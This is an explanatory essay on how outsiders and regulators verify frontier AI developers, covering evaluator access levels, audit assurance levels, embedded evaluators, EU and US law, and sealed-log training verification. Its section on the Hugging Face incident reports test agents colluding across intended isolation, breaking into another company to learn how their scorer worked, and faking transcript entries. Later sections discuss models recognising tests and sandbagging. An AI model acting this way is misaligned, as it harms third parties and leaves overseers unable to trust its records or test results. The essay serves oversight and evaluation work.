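AI companies already give some outsiders access to their models and offices, usually by invitation rather than legal requirement. This arrangement resembles managed access under the chemical weapons treaty, with the developer as prover and a small research organisation as verifier. Evaluators test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and whether it behaves as its developer intended. Auditors check a company's claims and working practices more broadly. The same organisation often does both jobs.

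### Three levels of access to a model

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels to make the term more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much background information they receive and how much time they have.

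Under Access Level 1 (AL1), or black-box access, the evaluator can ask the model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it. The evaluator still sees more than the public does. The developer supplies a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests and lets the evaluator switch off the filters around it. The evaluator can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It receives a description of the safeguards and has at least 20 business days for the evaluation.

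Getting a working answer to a dangerous question shows that a model has the ability, but failing to get one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, even though a differently worded question might have produced it immediately. Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 to uncover only obvious weaknesses, but it also requires the developer to expose fairly little, mainly the model's written reasoning, its standing instructions and the design of its safeguards.

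At AL2, or grey-box access, the evaluator also sees the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. It can calculate the chance of a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without waiting for the model to produce that answer. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model on its own data. If a little fine-tuning brings out a dangerous skill, the evaluator has a better idea of the most the model could do. It still cannot rule out hidden behaviour that neither questions nor fine-tuning reveals.

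The probabilities also give a clue to the model's size. A model calculates its long list of word scores from a much shorter internal list, and someone with enough outputs can work out the shorter list's length, which is related to the model's size. An evaluator at AL2 also learns which prompts get past the safety filters, and this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

AL3 is white-box access. The evaluator can read and change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs, and can train the model towards goals the evaluator chooses. The evaluator also receives the company's full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. This access helps the evaluator look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Charnock and colleagues expect the most accurate results at this level, but their evidence comes from models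 whose weights are public. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

AL3 puts the most valuable secrets at risk. An evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even the weights, and would learn how the company selects its data. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and offering the tools through a controlled interface, or by having evaluators work on its premises. Other researchers propose a neutral site where evaluators could test a hidden model. Under any of these measures, evaluators will still remember what they learned when they later work with a competitor. Evaluators also have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the company will release.

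Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could offer AL2 now, because existing technical and legal safeguards can contain the remaining risks. Time may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was too little time to design new tests or make much use of extra documents.

### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Even an evaluator with full access to one model knows little about the rest of the company. The developer might be using a more capable model internally, or ignoring its own rules on who may use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed a separate scale in the same month, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AALs rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whereas the access levels describe what a developer hands over. An audit with white-box access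 to one model could still have a low assurance level if the auditor had to take the company's word for everything else.

| Level | What the auditor can rule out | Feasible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some faults in a particular system, if the company's information is true | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Some faults in the wider company, with less reliance on its statements | Proposed as a near-term goal |
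| AAL-3 | More of both, with fewer assumptions | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI because auditors already know how to do it. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon, because the stakes are highest there and auditors need to look beyond individual models. Nobody can currently perform the audits that AAL-3 and AAL-4 require. To rule out deception entirely, an auditor would have to know that the company had no undisclosed models or training runs, which is the problem of undeclared compute inside a single firm.

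METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done several reviews that show what auditors can see today. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It could therefore judge whether the omitted passages supported the company's argument, but it relied on Anthropic for the answers. METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed this assessment to be repeated periodically, not only when a company releases a model.

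The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models, so the recommendations come from people with a stake in the field. That does not make the levels less useful, but nobody has yet tested whether a higher AAL leads auditors to find more violations.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the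 attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. It also let them question nine of its researchers and gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use to analyse the material.

But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar message boards that agents had been using since May and later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems.

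OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of them, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would help. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full inquiry should look into root causes and planned fixes, which it thought could take weeks or months.

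OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. It also removed details of how the unreleased model was trained. The investigators revised some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They could describe the terms of their work and say whether the cuts had removed anything important. They wrote that, apart from cuts noted in the text, nothing important to their conclusions was missing, though readers cannot check this themselves.

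Almost every conclusion depends on records that OpenAI selected and copied. For the first two visits, OpenAI picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could miss agents that only took part in the discussions. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this sample, they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

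A sample of 100 is large enough to support such a claim. If 5% of the messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, the chance of tracing all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. However, the investigators compared one set of OpenAI's records with another, so they could not have found an agent missing from both.

They had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that the unreleased model was never meant for the public, though they saw no sign of cuts in the transcripts. They had outside evidence for the end of the attack, because Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents on 13 July.

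The agents had interfered with some records. The investigators found small faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts and could not rule out better-hidden tampering. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents involved. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not be sure it was always honest.

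The main finding, that hundreds of agents worked together, is well supported because both the messages and the transcripts show it. The inquiry did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which AI developers agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

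Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work. The six evaluators have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps the team's work separate even from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

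Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly object to a cut without revealing what was removed. The other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

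| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
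| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, including during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

These terms give much less access than an employee has. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo accepts that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can talk to. Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further work, including a longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027.

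Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, evaluators who depend on interviews need employees to know what they are allowed to say.

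Outsiders have already found faults that the companies had missed. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Companies also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

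### Whether evaluators can be independent of their hosts

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it, because the auditor could lose its next contract over a harsh report. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two firms already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

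METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment for its assessments, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. But it still needs companies to give it access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that, while writing the Hugging Face report, they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators after an incident. They said this worry had affected their judgement about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. A nonprofit with its own funding can therefore face some of the same pressure as a paid auditor.

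Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar conflicts, since companies regularly open confidential files to financial auditors. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. They also propose that auditors work on standard terms and answer to a supervisory body that could withdraw their accreditation.

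Disclosing a conflict of interest would only warn readers about it. Standard terms of access would do more, because a company could no longer reward a friendly auditor with better access. But neither helps if the company can refuse to admit an auditor, so independence depends on auditors having a legal right of entry or on the company being worse off if it refuses.

For now, an evaluator's right to object publicly to redactions offers some protection, because a company that hides a damaging finding risks the evaluator saying that something important is missing. METR has this right at Anthropic, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions. SecureBio has less protection because Anthropic can refuse to let it publish at all.

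### Models that recognise tests

Even a fully independent evaluator with white-box access could reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but this might have been because it recognised that it was being tested rather than because it was honest.

If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, an evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would measure that 0.5% more precisely, but the rate in real tasks would still be ten times higher.

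The Hugging Face incident shows how much effort agents can put into working out how they will be judged. Many believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers, and they looked for ways to falsify the record, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. A model can therefore change its behaviour because it wrongly expects a particular test procedure.

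Deeper access can help evaluators deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators who can read the chain of thought can exclude tests in which the model writes that it has noticed, but this misses cases where it notices without writing it down. With white-box access, they can look for signs of sandbagging in the activations. Charnock and colleagues say that full transcripts of a company's internal tests would also help evaluators tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

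Evaluators can also study what the model does in ordinary use. Apollo plans to do this at OpenAI, where its assessment will include the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal work. A model is less likely to mistake real tasks for tests, but many real tasks come from customers, and Anthropic does not show METR customer data.

Even good evidence about one setting may not apply to another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said it is very difficult to ensure that evaluators can learn much from results beyond the specific settings they tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were such a group, and together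 they did some things that none of them could have done alone.

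## What the law lets regulators demand from developers

Evaluators whom a company invites in see only what it agrees to show them. A law can remove that choice by requiring developers to answer questions, specifying who receives the answers and penalizing false ones. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission broad powers of this kind. Several American states have narrower laws, and the White House has so far relied on a voluntary accord.

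### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to disclose different information to different audiences. A developer must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also give technical information to companies that build products on the model, and keep fuller documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

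These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission still calls informal talks its first tool of choice. When talks are not enough, it can request information under Article 91 of the Act, though at this stage it learns only what the developer writes down. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

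If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand the source code, the weights and access to the computers that run the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can access. This is potentially more than developers have voluntarily given any outside evaluator.

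The July rules also protect the verifier's secrets. The Commission can order a developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the developer cannot collect the test questions. But without those logs, the developer has less evidence of what the evaluators looked at or copied, so it has to trust the Commission more while exposing its most valuable files.

Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could make recruitment difficult because the most experienced evaluators already work with the companies. The developer can also object to an appointment.

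After an evaluation, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings, based on an initial finding that the developer broke the law.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access to a model. It has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

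For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. Suppose a false answer saves the company €100 million by avoiding a delay, and it keeps this benefit even if the Commission later finds out. By the deterrence condition, the chance of detection must exceed one in three, or be higher still if the company expects less than the maximum fine. Losing access to the European market could cost the company far more, so the power to withdraw a model may deter more than the fine does.

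### How the AI Act protects trade secrets

Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Articles 53 and 55 extend this protection to the documents that model developers hand over, and the July rules also bind outside experts to it.

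Secrets are harder to protect when the Commission prepares a fine, because the accused company has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from competitors. The July rules handle this with a form of managed access. The company receives documents with the secrets removed. Lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company, whom it has named in advance, can read the full versions, sometimes only on the Commission's premises, and may not pass on what they read. They must tell the Commission if they join the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years afterwards.

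A company cannot keep a document confidential just by labelling it secret. The Commission can demand a justification for each document, and may treat the document as non-confidential if the company gives none. It can also disclose a genuine secret when an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the owner at least a week's notice.

These safeguards limit who learns a secret and what they may do with it, but the Commission's staff and experts still see it. An information barrier like those designed for warheads would keep it from them too. A developer therefore has to trust the Commission's discretion and computer security. The Commission has to trust that the developer gave it the right model and complete records, and that it has no undeclared models.

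### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but most developers of the most advanced models have signed it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Under the code, "appropriate" access for evaluators can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match each of these phrases to one of their own access levels. On that reading, a developer could satisfy the code by giving evaluators black-box access, even though the Commission could demand the same model's weights.

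### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

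Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The second was for detailed summaries of training data and an account of how companies comply with copyright law. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries and had not joined the informal talks.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but this probably makes little difference to whether companies can ignore them. For general-purpose *models*, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Mondaq explains that a "simple" request creates no duty to reply when it concerns an AI *system*, such as a finished product.

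The Commission paid particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026). On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

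Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A fine can deter a company from lying or being careless, but it cannot make the company disclose information it does not have. The Commission would need access to the systems, or a requirement that companies keep better records, to learn about incidents that nobody at the company has noticed.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes the test and affects the European market. If the courts reject this view, the Commission may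 have no power to investigate a company's most capable model until the company releases it.

Staffing also limits the Commission. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Sending a questionnaire to 30 companies is far easier for them than examining 30 models.

Even so, a company that refuses the Commission access now risks a fine. Before August, the Commission depended on what companies offered. OpenAI gave it access to a new model while it still had none to Anthropic's Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

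### American state laws and the White House Accord

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a safety report with each new model. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Keeping the full text works a little like a commitment, because an investigator can later compare it with the published version. Unlike a hash, it does not prevent the company from altering the full text in the meantime.

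New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on similar companies. The clearest difference in disclosure is the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California.

| Regime | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers and, on demand, the model | AI Office and its experts; the public gets a summary of training data | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
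| California SB 53 | Risk plan, model reports and incidents | The public; incident reports go to the state's emergency office | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Risk plan, model reports and incidents | The public; incident reports go to a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | What the company agrees to show | The company's outside auditor | None |

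Neither state requires an outsider to check the published documents. Illinois goes further. SB 315 requires large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor can compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which readers of a safety report cannot do. The public will see at most the published findings, so it will have to trust the auditor. How much the audits prove will depend on what auditors can examine. An audit based mainly on documents the company selects would reach only the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The revenue threshold also leaves out a company that has raised billions of dollars for chips but has little revenue.

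Two California bills from 2025 concern those who check AI developers. SB 813, as first drafted, would let the state license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could voluntarily submit a model for certification, which would help them defend themselves in court if the model later injured someone. They would be disclosing secrets to a private body in return for legal protection, and that body could have the same conflict of interest as a paid auditor. AB 1405 would instead require disclosure from auditors, who would have to enrol on a public state register before carrying out audits that state law requires. Anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

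The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, so no court can punish a signatory for breaking it by refusing to admit an auditor or giving one a false answer. Other laws may still apply, since American authorities can act against companies that deceive consumers or investors. But a company that simply withdraws from the accord mainly risks its reputation.

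### Why disclosure alone gives little assurance

Developers who are legally required to publish information may still publish false information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data, including California's AB 2013. It finds an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and anyone's ability to check it.

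Suppose a developer states that it used no copyrighted novels. Someone with access only to the finished model could ask it to continue a passage from a novel. If the model fails, this proves little, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request. Even a word-for-word continuation is not conclusive, because models can sometimes produce one without having trained on the passage. Questioning a model also cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned, because those facts leave no trace in the model.

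Shen and colleagues also consider having the developer say, on request, whether a particular document was in the training data, which would reveal less than disclosing the whole dataset. This would help an author who wants to know about one book, but a verifier could not check the answer without the dataset that the developer is trying to protect.

Campaigners for AI transparency often take food labels as their model, but enforcement of those labels in the United States has been weak. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible agencies gave up random testing, even though laboratories can measure vitamins. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Checking an AI company's training data is technically harder than measuring vitamins, and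 few government agencies have the experts to do it.

Developers can also have a financial incentive to stay silent. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books risks being sued by their publishers. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty under California's unfair competition law is at most $2,500 per violation. A $10 million lawsuit prompted by an honest disclosure would cost 4,000 times as much as one such penalty. Shen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not demand unverifiable disclosures without also creating the means to verify them.

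Their evidence concerns training data, but safety reports have the same weakness. When a company reports that a model failed to help with a biological weapon in 500 tests, readers cannot tell whether it ran only those 500 or ran 5,000 and chose the best 500, though an auditor with the complete logs could. The AI Act is stronger here than a law that only requires publication, because the Commission can respond to a doubtful answer by demanding documents or access to the model.

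### What a regulator can do that a rival state cannot

Under the July rules, the Commission has five years to fine a company for a false answer, and each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. During that time, an employee might report the lie through the AI Office's whistleblower channel. For AI products that a company builds on its own models, the Office can also inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. A company that signs a false statement therefore risks being contradicted later by its own documents or staff.

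A rival state has none of these powers over a developer in another country. The Chinese government cannot order an American company to produce its records, fine it for lying or protect an employee who reports it, and the US government cannot do so in China. Each would have to rely on penalties such as sanctions.

Rival governments could each regulate their own companies and report the results to each other. This would work only if they trusted each other's reports, and a government that wanted to break the agreement could tell its regulator to ignore violations. Domestic laws may also exempt the activities that worry a rival most. The AI Act, for example, does not cover military uses, as Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, confirmed in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. An agreement between rivals therefore needs evidence that a verifier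 can check without relying on the other government's word or its courts.

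## Checking a training run from sealed logs

A developer could provide evidence of this kind by keeping a hashed log of each training run and letting a verifier check parts of it later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives a high-level design for doing this, both between a government and its companies and between rival governments, but leaves several problems unsolved. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained in 2022.

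### How Shavit's protocol works

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide the weights among many chips. Under Shavit's protocol, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work at random moments and copy the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep the copy. The firmware would hash the copy and either store the hash on the chip or send it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each snapshot.

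One chip's share of the weights reveals little about the model, but it identifies the training run. Its millions or billions of numbers depend on the data, code and settings, and a different run would almost never produce the same ones. The developer also keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the training data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). For every hash a chip logs, the developer must supply hashes of a transcript that accounts for it.

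Inspectors then choose chips at random and examine them at the data centre or a neutral site. They check the serial number and read the logged hashes. They also look for damage, because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features but usually leaves marks in doing so.

Finally, the verifier chooses segments of the transcript to replay on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer loads the real data and weights, and the cluster checks them against the hashes. It then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next training steps and compares the result with the weights the chip logged. The verifier can use the same cluster to check that the run complied with the rules, for example by testing the finished model or searching the training data for code that exploits security flaws.

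Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so Shavit also proposes a directory of who owns each chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. An international body could count the chips as they left these factories and record every later sale. Inspectors would know that something was wrong if a developer could not show them a chip listed under its name.

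### Who sees the data and weights

| Step | What the verifier sees | Who holds the readable data |
|---|---|---|
| A chip records a snapshot | A hash | The developer |
| The developer reports its transcript | Hashes, and perhaps how far the weights moved between checkpoints | The developer |
| Inspectors examine a chip | Serial number, logged hashes and any damage | The developer, which can remove storage drives first |
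| The cluster replays a segment | Pass or fail | The cluster, which keeps no permanent copy |
| The cluster checks the rules | The agreed results, such as a test score | The cluster, which keeps no permanent copy |

The trusted cluster therefore serves as an information barrier. The developer has to trust that it leaks nothing, and the verifier has to trust that its computations are correct. Two rival governments would have to build or supervise it together.

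The verifier also has to trust the firmware. Chips would run only firmware that the chipmaker had signed, and the chipmaker would sign only versions that record snapshots. But a chipmaker could secretly help a developer in its own country by adding a way to turn off the snapshots. Shavit suggests making the security hardware's designs open so that a suspicious government could examine them, but notes that nobody has a complete defence against sabotage in the supply chain.

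The developer's code may be harder to protect than its weights. Different programs store weights in different parts of a chip's memory, and the firmware has to locate them. To solve this, a server trusted by the verifier could approve the code before it runs, but Shavit considers this more invasive.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

If a fraction *f* of the records shows a violation, *n* random samples catch at least one with probability

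1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a fraction *f* of the records show a violation, each random sample misses them with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* samples all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 1%, 300 samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those records. That chance is about the same for 100,000 records as for ten million, provided *f* is the same.

The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict or influence the choice of samples and has committed to its records beforehand. It also assumes that every record is in the pool and that the verifier recognises every violation it samples. If the verifier recognises only half of the violations, *f* is effectively 0.5%, and the chance of detection with 300 samples falls to 78%. Sampling cannot detect a violation in a record that is missing from the pool, however many samples the verifier takes.

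In Shavit's version, *f* is the share of chips that took part in the forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip recorded a snapshot of it. If firmware takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that works on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance of recording at least one.

Shavit used this to estimate how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world, assuming ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would occupy roughly 1,300 of these chips for 30 days, or 0.013% of the total. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days after it ends, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips in each 30-day period, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

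Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. The next estimates are for ordinary H100s, with the same 90% chance of detection:

| Size of run | Samples a year if the prover has 100,000 chips | Samples a year if it has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ operations) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (2.6 × 10²⁴) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights (9.9 × 10²⁴) | 771 | 77,200 |
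| Projected model with 1 trillion weights (1.3 × 10²⁶) | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers a developer's chance of detection by less than 5%, since inspectors get more opportunities to find the chips. A government could instead spread a run across several companies, so the worldwide estimate treats all chips as one pool.

The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit. Snapshots from the first half do not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. A verifier can allow for this by setting its own threshold at half the agreed one. All these figures come from the formula, not from a trial, and the inspector count excludes anyone needed to replay transcripts.

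### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

Shavit adapted the replay step from a method for settling who owns a model, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The owner saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier reruns the steps between a few pairs of them. A thief who stole only the finished weights would have no checkpoints to show. *Proof-of-Learning* focuses on forgeries that take less compute than honest training, because a thief who has to redo all the work gains nothing from the theft.

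Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed the checks. A developer that breaks an AI agreement is also a more capable opponent than a thief, because it has the real transcript to work from and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to hide it.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a stricter standard, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer has to convince the verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights, even if the developer could use more compute for a forgery than it used for training.

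Choi and colleagues' main defence stops the developer from freely choosing the starting point. A number called the seed determines both the random weights that training begins from and the random order in which it takes the data. They calculate the seed by hashing the whole dataset together with a short number that the developer picks, so changing one character of the data changes the starting weights and the order. This makes it very hard to work backwards from the finished weights to an innocent-looking dataset.

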